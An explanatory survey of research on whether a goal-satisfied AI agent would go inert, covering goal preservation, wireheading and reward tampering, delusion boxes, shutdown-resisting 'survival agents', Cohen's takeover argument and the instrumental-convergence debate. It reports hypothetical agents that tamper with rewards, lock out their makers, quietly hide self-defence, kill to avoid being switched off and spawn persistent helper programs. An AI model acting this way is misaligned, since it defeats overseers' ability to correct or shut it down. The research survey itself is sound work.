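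Omohundro describes a machine that wants to improve itself and whose goals give it a reason to get past the barrier. A realistic agent has no such reason to replace its goal with a constant function, so it may not make the change even if it can, as the agents in Theorem 16 can.

Menezes's "protection limit" is the level of intelligence at which a machine can defeat the best human-made lock. Greater intelligence helps a machine defeat locks, but it also helps a realistic machine foresee what rewriting its goal would lead to. This removes the reason to expect a designed machine to shut itself down once it passes the limit. A realistic machine above the limit would behave much like one below it.

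The machine could also edit the procedure that makes it realistic, replacing realistic scoring with hedonistic scoring. Theorem 16 covers this case because it applies to changes of policy as well as changes of goal. A realistic agent would predict that a hedonistic successor would soon abandon the chess game, and it would score that future at 1 rather than 6. The designers' difficulty is in first building an agent that scores the future realistically and can predict the effects of modifying itself.

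Menezes expected the paperclip maximizer to be a threat only until it broke the lock on its goal. If the reply is right, the machine would not rewrite its goal even then, so it would remain a threat however intelligent it became, and it would also try to stop anyone else from rewriting the goal.

### When an agent would change its goal on purpose

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe cases in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goal. In one, a complicated utility function takes up memory and computing time, so an agent might delete a part that it doesn't expect to use. Suppose that keeping one clause reduces utility by 0.1 units, and that the clause has a 1% chance of ever mattering and would add 5 units if it did. Its expected benefit is only 0.05 units, so the agent does better to delete it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine that has one goal if a mathematical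 conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the machine has proved the conjecture, it can discard the second goal.

An agent might also have a goal about its own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent motivated by compassion. Omohundro describes a machine whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. It does best by changing the stored function. He calls this kind of goal very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build a system with it.

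Menezes's outcome could arise if a machine's final goal were to have a fully satisfied utility function. Such a machine would be right, by its present goal, to install a constant function. Yampolskiy's suggestion that a machine might discover a "meta-goal" of fulfilling goals in general describes much the same case. But the machine would need to have that goal already. A paperclip maximizer would not acquire it just by learning how utility functions work.

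The most practical exception is bargaining. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that an agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the new function to a rival. The rival would know that the agent would retaliate even if doing so harmed the agent itself, and might decide not to attack.

Miller and colleagues develop this idea with a game between an AI and a person called Alice. The AI wants Alice to be nice and promises her a reward if she is. Her being nice would raise the AI's utility by 10, and giving the reward would lower it by 2. Once Alice has been nice, the AI has no reason to give the reward. She foresees this, so she is mean and the AI gets nothing. But if the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise would lower its utility by 5, Alice can see that it will give the reward, so she is nice. By its old function,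 the AI ends up with 10 − 2 = 8.

They say that three conditions are likely to account for most changes of this kind:

- The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

In a story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximizer gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. Later it becomes powerful enough to convert everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It defends its new goal just as it would have defended the old one, searching itself for a hidden switch that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal.

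A constant utility function would be useless for such bargaining. An agent that is satisfied whatever happens loses nothing by breaking a promise, so nobody has a reason to trust it. An agent with no rivals has nobody to bargain with, and Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe to leave its utility function alone. Yampolskiy had earlier thought that a machine in this situation would lack the evolutionary pressure to avoid wireheading.

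### When the goal is a reward signal

An agent that preserves its goal may still have a goal that is easy to satisfy by cheating. The chess agent's utility function is "the latest reward". Suppose the agent could tamper with the chess program to make it report a reward of 1 every turn. By the agent's present function, tampering is worth 10, honest play 6, and rewriting the goal 1. A realistic agent would therefore tamper with the reward rather than rewrite its goal. Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't cover tampering with the input to the utility function.

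Hibbard recounts an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that agents of several kinds would do this. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others. The agent assigns probability p to the box existing. The box would give it a reward of 1, so looking for the box is worth at least p. Suppose honest work yields an average reward of 0.6 if the box exists. It can't yield more than 1 if the box doesn't exist, so honest work is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p). Looking for the box is therefore certain to be the better choice once p exceeds about 0.71, and the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

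Miller and colleagues discuss a similar machine, which measures its progress towards some goal X with an internal counter they call a "utilometer". The machine discovers that it can raise the number directly, without doing any more of X. They argue that its goal was always a high number on the utilometer, and that pursuing X was only the best way it had found to get one. On their account, people who think the machine has abandoned its goal are mistaken about what that goal was.

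This interpretation keeps the logic of goal preservation intact but makes it less informative. Whenever a machine seems to drop one goal for another, a defender can say that its real goal was something else. Nobody can then use the theory to predict whether a particular machine will wirehead without first finding out what its goal is, and knowing what the designer intended isn't enough to establish that.

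Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it doesn't need to play chess, because it can just increase the number. He says the problem disappears if the function refers to what the robot's makers want to happen in the world. The paper's abstract, which he posted in 2007, predicts that almost all systems will protect the instruments that measure their utility from corruption, which makes sense for a machine whose goal is to win games, because it needs an accurate count.

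*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* expresses this difference in two formulas. For each action, a reward agent considers the states that might follow and adds up the rewards it expects to observe. A utility agent adds up the utility of those states, and the reward signal doesn't appear in its formula. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user delightful delusions and makes them useless to the real world. The reward agent would enter the machine if offered the chance, but the utility agent would not.

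Hibbard proposes building agents of the second kind by having them learn a model of the world and defining their utility over that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs in his model of the world rather than about what he sees. An agent like this has a reason to avoid deluding itself, because a delusion would make its model less accurate.

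In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, an agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position of a switch it can observe. The switch takes a new random value every four steps. By watching, the agent gets three predictions in four right and guesses the other, for an average of 0.875. If it used a delusion box all the time, it could no longer see the switch and would average 0.5. Hibbard notes that this protection is weaker in a fully predictable world, where an agent that had already learned an accurate model would place no further value on observing.

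The harder problem is to specify the utility function. A chess designer can list the winning positions, but nobody can easily write down a function for "make humans happy", especially in terms of a neural network's internal representations. In the companion paper, Everitt and Hutter suggest letting the agent learn the function from rewards while barring some of its actions. For each action, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward it would expect from its current beliefs about which states are good. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. Suppose the possible rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the agent has no idea which positions are good. It would then give a reward of 1 a probability of one third. If it tampered with its sensor, it would be certain of observing 1. The predictions differ, so the agent may not tamper with the sensor.

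Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way tries to improve the state of the world and has no incentive to manipulate the evidence. Their proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they don't settle how to specify its initial beliefs reliably. The agent obeys the rule only because its designers built it in, so over a longer period the rule would last only if the agent didn't want to remove it.

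All these models contain an agent that calculates which action will bring the most reward. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with rewards generally does not produce such an agent. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system rewarded for winning at chess may come to care about winning, or about something that usually went along with winning, without caring about the reward. Such a system would see no point in tampering with the reward signal. If it understood that tampering would retrain it to want something else, preserving its present goal would be a reason not to tamper.

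There is also reason to expect trained systems to pursue reward. When doing the intended task doesn't earn the most reward, a system that aims at the reward will collect at least as much of it as an equally capable system that aims at the task. If training includes many such situations, it might gradually favour systems that aim at the reward. Such a system needs some idea of what the reward is and how its actions affect it. A system with broad knowledge of its own training might have this understanding, though a simple game player may lack it.

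Cheating during training is consistent with both accounts. The robot gripper that fooled its camera might have been trying to obtain a reward, or it might have learned a movement that had been rewarded before. To tell these apart, researchers would need to offer a system a new way of getting the reward that training had never reinforced, and see whether the system used it.

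## What an agent does once its goal is permanently satisfied

Menezes expects an agent to stop once it has reached a satisfied state, either by installing a constant utility function or, if its goal was reward, by taking control of its reward signal. Whether it stops depends mostly on how it scores futures in which someone has switched it off.

### When every future scores the same

If the chess agent has replaced its utility function with the constant 1, and every step still scores 1 even after someone unplugs it, then all its possible futures have the same value. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent is therefore indifferent between these futures and has no more reason to stay inactive than to act.

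Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than install this constant, and their proof holds whatever the agent does in the world at the same time.

What the agent does next therefore depends on how its program breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues let their agents break ties arbitrarily. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses agents that take whichever tied action comes first in a fixed order, like that of words in a dictionary. Under that rule, a robot whose list begins with "do nothing" would stay still forever. If the list began with "drive forward" instead, the robot would keep driving and could do a lot of damage, even though it wouldn't be pursuing anything.

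The sliding-blocks program has the same problem. After the rewrite, every branch of its search tree scores infinity. If the program returns the first of the best branches, it will probably keep sliding tiles, perhaps the same tile back and forth.

The infinite score that makes the rewrite unbeatable also leaves the agent with no basis for choosing between actions afterwards. The original puzzle function subtracts a point for each step, which would seem to favour rest, but this penalty has no effect on a constant infinity, because infinity minus 1 and infinity minus 1,000 are both infinity. Differences in probability have no effect either, because a 1% chance of an infinite score has the same expected value as a 99% chance.

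If the score is finite, a penalty for acting breaks the tie between acting and resting. Suppose each action subtracts 0.01 from the score and resting subtracts nothing. Resting forever scores 100 and acting at every step scores 99, so the agent rests.

But the same penalty can also give the agent a reason to act. Suppose the agent's makers are about to restore its old function and have it work on chess again from the next turn. Under the new function, that future effort would carry a total penalty of 0.99. If the agent can lock its makers out with a single action that carries a penalty of 0.01, it should do so and then rest.

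A hedonistic agent has a stronger reason to lock them out. It would score the restored future by the restored function, which gives an average of 0.6 points a turn, so it stands to lose about 40 of its 100 points. Menezes has to assume hedonistic scoring for the agent to rewrite its goal in the first place. If the agent keeps scoring that way, its options won't all score the same as long as someone might change the goal back. Everitt and colleagues remark that the chess agent only has to make sure nobody changes its goal back, although their formal model leaves out changes made by other people.

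Some researchers want to produce a limited form of indifference on purpose. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) covers ways of adjusting an agent's rewards so that it doesn't care about one feature of its environment, such as whether someone turns it off. This indifference should last even if the agent becomes far more capable than the people controlling it. Such an agent still has a reason to do its job well, whereas an agent with a constant function doesn't care about the off switch, the job, or anything it might break.

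### When reward arrives only while the agent runs

Now suppose the agent scores 1 for each step it runs and 0 for each step after a shutdown. Its goal is still trivial, since it only has to keep running, but its possible futures no longer all have the same total score.

Let p be the chance of a shutdown at each step. The chance that the agent is still running k steps from now is (1 − p)ᵏ, and discounting multiplies the value of that step by γᵏ. The total is

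1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 per step and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the agent's expected discounted reward is about 50. If the agent cuts the risk to 0.1%, this rises to about 91. It would accept a drop in reward to 0.56 per step to get the lower risk. So an agent of this kind has a strong reason to defend itself even when its goal is perfectly satisfied.

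The agent's reason to reduce risk is stronger the further ahead it looks. The same cut in risk raises the total only from 1.98 to 2.00 if γ is 0.5, but from 99 to 909 if γ is 0.9999.

This is the survival agent, and it is why Everitt and colleagues advise designers to take extra care to avoid hedonistic agents. They leave open when a hedonistic agent would become a survival agent and when it would merely be indifferent to shutdown. The sum above implies that it would become a survival agent only if it scores running higher than not running.

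An agent can defend itself without openly resisting. Suppose people are more likely to switch off a machine that behaves strangely, so that open resistance would raise the risk from 1% to 2%. Resisting would then reduce the total from 50 to about 34, so the agent would do better to keep quiet. It might look inert to an observer until it found a safer way to protect itself.

### Which agents would deceive themselves

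An agent can also reach a satisfied state through false observations, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The box represents any way an agent could falsify what it observes, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, which differ in what they score and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What raises its score | What it does with the box |
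|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Writes those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Writes a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Avoids constant use, since it learns little from observations it wrote |

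The goal-seeking agent will try the box even if it thinks the box is unlikely to exist. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the honest route takes ten steps and faking the observations takes two, faking is 2⁸ = 256 times as valuable when it works. The agent will therefore try the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 256 chance that the box exists.

Hibbard points out that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the real environment if the box can't generate every observation at random with equal probability. A box that produced perfect noise might keep surprising the agent.

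Using the box doesn't make an agent inert. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to falsify its reward, so it can still reason and take in information about the world. Ring and Orseau contrast this with human drug use. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world.

Up to this point the agents are immortal and lose nothing by deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite an agent's code. They define a survival agent, which scores 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reinforcement-learning agent that has a delusion box.

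In the comparison, an agent's code can change only by being replaced with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets its reward to 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent gives itself a reward of 1 at every step until it is replaced. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, and the survival agent's utility is defined the same way. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both.

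This result covers agents that already know how their environment works. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

The other agents face harder choices when they can die. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might pursue the real goal instead. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to prediction errors, which lower its score. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, but it has to keep finding things out as well. It cannot get maximum utility indefinitely, so it never reaches the satisfied state.

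Ring and Orseau also describe how a survival agent could stagnate. If pressing a button deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it, the agent will, after enough experience, never press it again. The agent then wouldn't find out if the button later became harmless or useful. It would stay active but miss part of what it could learn. A survival agent benefits from understanding its environment, since this helps it avoid danger, but only as long as it can explore safely.

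### Taking control of the source of reward

The delusion box gives an agent a ready-made way to cheat. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked why an agent would come to seek control of its reward when its designers meant the reward only as information about something else.

Suppose that whenever people are pleased with an agent's work, they press a button that sends it a reward. The agent could conclude that reward comes from pleasing people or from the button being pressed, since everything it has seen fits both explanations. It can test them by getting the button pressed when nobody is pleased. The reward will still arrive, which supports the second explanation. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself was what people wanted, so the agent has an incentive to take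 control of the signal.

Cohen defends the paper in a long essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He claims there that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an environment it has to learn about, would cause everyone to die if six assumptions hold:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
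3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test looks cheap whichever is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

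In this case the agent competes with people for resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the prediction that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for things like growing food.

An agent already receiving the maximum reward can still have a reason to want more energy, because energy can help it avoid shutdown. In the survival sum, with γ at 0.99, cutting the risk of shutdown from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the total from 91 to 99, and removing the remaining risk adds about 1 more. The gains shrink but never quite reach zero, so even a tiny gain in security is worth having if using energy doesn't lower the agent's score.

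Each assumption could fail. Cohen thinks that an agent that has only seen chessboards might well violate assumption 3, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory for it than one involving the Earth, a computer and a particular memory cell. An agent that cares only about the near future might violate assumption 4, because a test would use up too much of the time it cares about. Shutting the agent and its operator in a sealed room might make assumption 5 false.

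He nevertheless gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by developers who aren't trying to avoid the problem will violate at least one of the assumptions. He adds up the chances of several possible routes to survival, using figures he describes as deliberately optimistic, and gets at most 61%. These are personal judgments, and a reader who doubts one assumption could reach a very different total.

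Turner raised the main objection, that a system trained with rewards may not be trying to get reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out early what produces reward in each game and then do that. His critics answered that people manage this with prior ideas about what success looks like. Cohen thinks the difference is only one of wording, because treating reward as evidence of success and then pursuing success amounts to pursuing reward. He adds that an agent that finds pursuing reward effective in new games would at least consider doing it elsewhere.

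The example shows that some tasks require an agent to learn from reward deliberately, but not that the agent would value reward above everything else once it could control the reward signal. In the online discussion of *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a commenter compares the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but may still refuse them because he foresees that they would change what he cares about. The monk already has a goal to protect, whereas Cohen's agent is still using reward to find out what its goal is. The disagreement is largely over whether an advanced trained system would resemble the monk or Cohen's agent.

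Designers might also try to remove the incentive, using the design principles in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Cohen objects that the paper's remedy for tampering with the inputs to a reward function works only if the agent's environment is already known. For a machine acting in the real world, people would have to write a perfect model of that world by hand.

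### When rewards are negative

An agent might also value being shut down more than continuing to run. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied this possibility in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) using AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a general learning agent. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to reason about what very capable agents would do.

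The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to one observation, 0.3 to another, and 0 to all others. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. Their Theorem 5 shows that an agent maximising expected reward values this kind of death exactly as it would value a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even if no designer chose that value.

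An agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and at least one available action has positive value (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

Designers could therefore reverse the agent's attitude to death by subtracting 1 from every reward. This wouldn't change the choices of an agent that is certain to live forever, because every future loses the same amount. But the value of death stays at 0. An agent receiving 0.6 a step would prefer to live, but after the subtraction it would receive −0.4 a step and prefer to die.

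The table applies the survival sum to an agent that gets the same score at every step while it runs, with γ at 0.99 and shutdown worth 0.

| Score per step while running | 10% risk of shutdown per step | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −9.2 | −50.3 | −91.0 |

The middle row matters for Menezes's argument. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best constant reward an agent can give itself is 1, and it becomes a survival agent. If they run from −1 to 0, the best constant reward is 0, the same value as death, so the agent is indifferent to survival. Both agents are as satisfied as their scales allow. Martin and colleagues leave out situations in which every action is worth zero, on the grounds that the agent has no interesting decision to make.

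Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a "tripwire". An agent built this way would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Designers wouldn't have to specify or enforce a prohibition that a clever agent might get around. The agent would still act with a purpose until it died, however. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, since it might, for example, provoke people into destroying it.

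An agent that has to learn about its environment behaves less predictably, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts out assigning equal probability to a safe world and a world with a 1% risk of death per step. If it survives 100 steps, its belief in the risky world falls to about 27%, and after 500 steps to less than 1%, even if the risky world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk it faces goes to zero over time, whatever the true risk is. A survival agent that reasoned this way would see less and less reason to add to its defences.

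A survival agent might keep up its old defences indefinitely because it has never tried doing without them. Similarly, in another of their examples, AIXI can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe, and it may go on believing that the fall would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps the death interpretation but discusses two ways of computing value. Under one, a future in which the agent dies after two steps adds nothing to the value, not even the rewards from those two steps. The survival sum counts rewards earned before death, as Martin and colleagues do. It includes the risk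 of shutdown explicitly, so it doesn't depend on any interpretation of AIXI's missing probability.

### The conditions for inertness

Suppose the agent's score while running is fixed at c per step, and a shutdown is worth 0. Write S(p) for the survival sum at risk p. An action that costs k once and changes the risk from p to q then alters the agent's total by

c × (S(q) − S(p)) − k

A satisfied agent becomes inert when all of the following hold:

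- No action can raise its score per step, and none is needed to keep that score where it is.
- For every action that would change its risk of shutdown, the gain is no larger than the cost.
- Acting always costs something on balance, or the program does nothing when its options tie.

If c is 0, any positive cost is enough to keep the agent still, provided nobody is about to put it back to work. If c is 1 and the risk is 1%, an action that cuts the risk to 0.1% is worth taking unless it costs more than about 41. If the risk is already 0.01%, eliminating it is worth only about 1, so the agent should rest if the action needed costs 2. Even a survival agent can therefore become inert once it is safe enough, though it would start acting again if a new threat appeared.

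Costs can't make Menezes's agent meet the last condition, because they don't reduce its infinite score. The agent becomes inert only if its program happens to do nothing when all its options score the same.

An agent might also choose to become inert. *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes an agent offered an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts if the reward is larger than anything else it could obtain. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and cannot recover.

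An agent's effects may also continue after it becomes inert. Cohen argues that an agent trying to secure its reward might start other programs to help, and would have good reason to make them work without further instructions. If the original agent then stopped, or someone switched it off, those programs could keep protecting its reward channel.

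## Whether the drive to persist comes only from evolution

A satisfied agent may keep acting if it gains something by continuing to exist. Menezes doesn't expect a designed agent to gain anything this way. He thinks evolved intelligence has an implicit goal of persisting, while designed intelligence has only the goal its maker gave it. Both claims are open to dispute, since a designed agent might protect itself to achieve some other goal, and evolution can produce beings that neglect their own survival or lose complex abilities.

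### Survival as an evolved instinct

Menezes calls the goal of persistence "almost tautological" in evolved systems, because whatever fails to replicate dies out. Every known intelligent being evolved, so people tend to treat the desire to keep existing as a feature of intelligence itself. Menezes considers this a hidden assumption behind many stories of hostile AI.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They say that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, helped some animals survive, but that it is only a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any.

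Zador and LeCun's animal examples concern dominance more than survival. Elephants and orangutans are both highly intelligent, but female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, and orangutans live largely alone. An elephant that doesn't try to rule other elephants still eats, drinks and avoids danger. The examples therefore show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not whether it can exist without a drive to survive.

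In an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains the survival instinct as a product of evolution. Evolution gives animals immediate goals, such as food, safety, sex and status, which usually led to reproduction in the environments where their ancestors lived, so no animal needs to want to spread its genes. An animal has to be alive to pursue almost any of these goals, so staying alive became a central goal too. Boudry thinks people project this evolved instinct onto machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that pleads with the astronaut disconnecting it.

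Boudry can also imagine an intelligence with no overarching goals at all, one that "simply sits there, understanding without striving". It would look much like Menezes's inert machine, except that it would have been inactive from the start, without having rewritten anything.

Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not value food, safety or its own survival for their own sake. He writes that its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. But he disagrees with Boudry about whether such a mind would value its survival as a means of counting more sand.

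### Survival as a means to other goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off. An unplugged robot plays no more games, so its utility function gives that future a very low score. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, his 2013 paper, adds that a robot that expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop the owner permanently, and that a simple chess utility function includes no penalty for murder.

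Bostrom states more carefully when an agent has reason to persist. Its final goal must concern the future, and it must be able to make achieving that goal more likely by continuing to exist. These conditions don't always hold. For example, LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to leave the stronger in control.

Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

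If the argument is right, the fear of harmful goals and the fear of self-preservation, which Menezes treats as separate, overlap. The chess robot would protect itself because it was pursuing a goal, even without an evolutionary history.

Omohundro also gives a reason why a machine might become more rational without competition. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, wasting time and energy without improving its situation. Rival species or businesses can exploit such irrational behaviour, and the losses push the agent to change. But evolution and markets act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that examined its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and remove them if doing so took few enough resources.

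The computer scientist Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a small model in a 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button, even though the model includes no fear, hatred or instinct for survival.

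Zador objected that killing people is risky because others might retaliate. In the example, if pressing the button carried a 5% chance of losing the coffee, the robot would expect only 0.95 and would leave the button alone. Russell replied that his claim was about the model as he had defined it, where pressing the button is the best solution. Zador also said that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. A robot that did this would still be preserving itself.

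In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that the participants should instead have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system will learn to seek it. Russell's model shows that self-protection can be optimal without an instinct for it, but one hand-built example can't show how often this happens.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in preserving itself would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. This is true if the robot's score is fixed at delivery. If the robot maximises the probability that the coffee has arrived, and it is 99.9% sure, it could gain up to 0.001 by staying switched on to check. A small penalty for running would cancel that incentive.

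He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired ones. In Russell's model, the strength of an instrumental subgoal depends on the situation. Avoiding interference is worth 0.01 to the robot if the risk is 1%, and 0.5 if the risk is 50%. An animal's fear of death is less flexible, since it usually persists after the animal has eaten and raised its young. A machine that valued survival only as a means to its goal would accept being shut down once its work was complete, or if a better machine was ready to take over.

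### A formal model and its assumptions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express this kind of argument mathematically. Their model divides the world into regions, each with its own state. On every turn, the agent chooses an action for each region and which resources to spend there. Some actions produce new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total.

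Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to examine whether an agent would leave a region alone if the region's state never affected its score. They call a plan in one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and also yields something new. Making solar panels is an example, because the panels later collect more energy than they took to make.

They prove three theorems:

- If a cheap lunch in a region fits with an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy gathers resources there (Theorem 1).
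- If those resources would let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy gathers resources in the region (Theorem 2).
- The same holds if the agent does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there (Theorem 3).

Suppose the agent can score 10 in the rest of the world without a region's resources and 14 with them. If it is indifferent to the region, it will take the resources. It will also take them if the region's state can change its score by at most 3, because the resources add 4. If the region's state could change its score by 5, Theorem 3 would no longer apply, and the agent might leave the region alone.

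In their worked example, the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits set to 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X, to gain one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. If those regions contain enough 0s, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in each of the other regions. In the regions covered by its goal, it burns the 0s or changes them to 1s, leaving at most one 0 in each region.

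These results rest on strong assumptions. All the sets in the model are finite, and regions affect each other only through the resources the agent holds. The agent cares only about the final state and always finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say assumes it is more or less omniscient. They think a powerful system that only approximated this would act similarly if it could work out how, but the model doesn't show when a limited system would begin to act this way.

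The most important assumption here is that the agent stands outside its environment, like a player in a board game, so nothing in the world can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can model self-preservation "only crudely", by adding a possible state of some region that, once reached, leaves the agent's actions with no effect. The theorems are therefore mainly about acquiring resources. They support the claim about survival only by analogy, because staying alive, like having more resources, keeps more actions available to the agent.

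Theorem 2 also requires the agent to be able to improve its score. An agent that has replaced its utility function with a constant can't, so it no longer needs resources or its own survival as a means to anything. Under Theorem 1 it might still gather resources, but doing nothing would score equally well. Menezes could therefore accept everything Omohundro says about the chess robot and still expect the robot to lose interest in surviving once it had rewritten its goal. Menezes would still have to answer the earlier objections that a competent agent would preserve its goal and that an agent that scores only while running would defend itself.

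### Boudry's objection to the word "goal"

Boudry thinks the argument for self-preservation relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess engine has the goal of winning in a loose sense, because it picks moves that make winning more likely. But its goal covers only a single game, or even a single move, and no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. People's goals last longer and apply across many situations, and Boudry argues that only goals like these give a general reason to stay alive.

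The chess engine is weaker evidence than it looks, because its knowledge and options are as narrow as its goal. It has no model of being unplugged and can only choose moves, so it would stay passive whatever its goal was. Omohundro's robot has a model of people unplugging it and is able to stop them. Ordinary chess engines therefore can't show whether a narrow goal would keep that robot passive.

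Boudry recommends that designers give AI systems conditional, time-limited goals, such as doing a task only while running and always subject to further instructions. The exact wording of such a goal affects whether the system has a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a cleaning robot expects to clean ten more rooms. If it earns a point for each room it cleans while running, it would lose ten points by being shut down, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its designers give it those ten points when they switch it off, it loses nothing. The indifference methods mentioned earlier aim at something like this. The number of points has to be accurate, because a robot that received twelve points for being switched off would have a reason to provoke a shutdown.

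He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. This removes the benefit of resisting, as long as the designers can define and detect resistance. The rule might not cover a robot that hid its mistakes so that nobody ever wanted to switch it off.

LeCun also trusts designers to include safeguards, and in the 2019 exchange he compared an AI without them to a car without brakes. But a rule against resisting shutdown is an explicit countermeasure, and Omohundro claimed only that a tendency toward self-preservation would appear without one. On this point, the two sides disagree more about how easily designers can add safeguards than about what would happen without them. Boudry, however, rejects the claim that self-preservation follows inevitably from high intelligence or long-term objectives.

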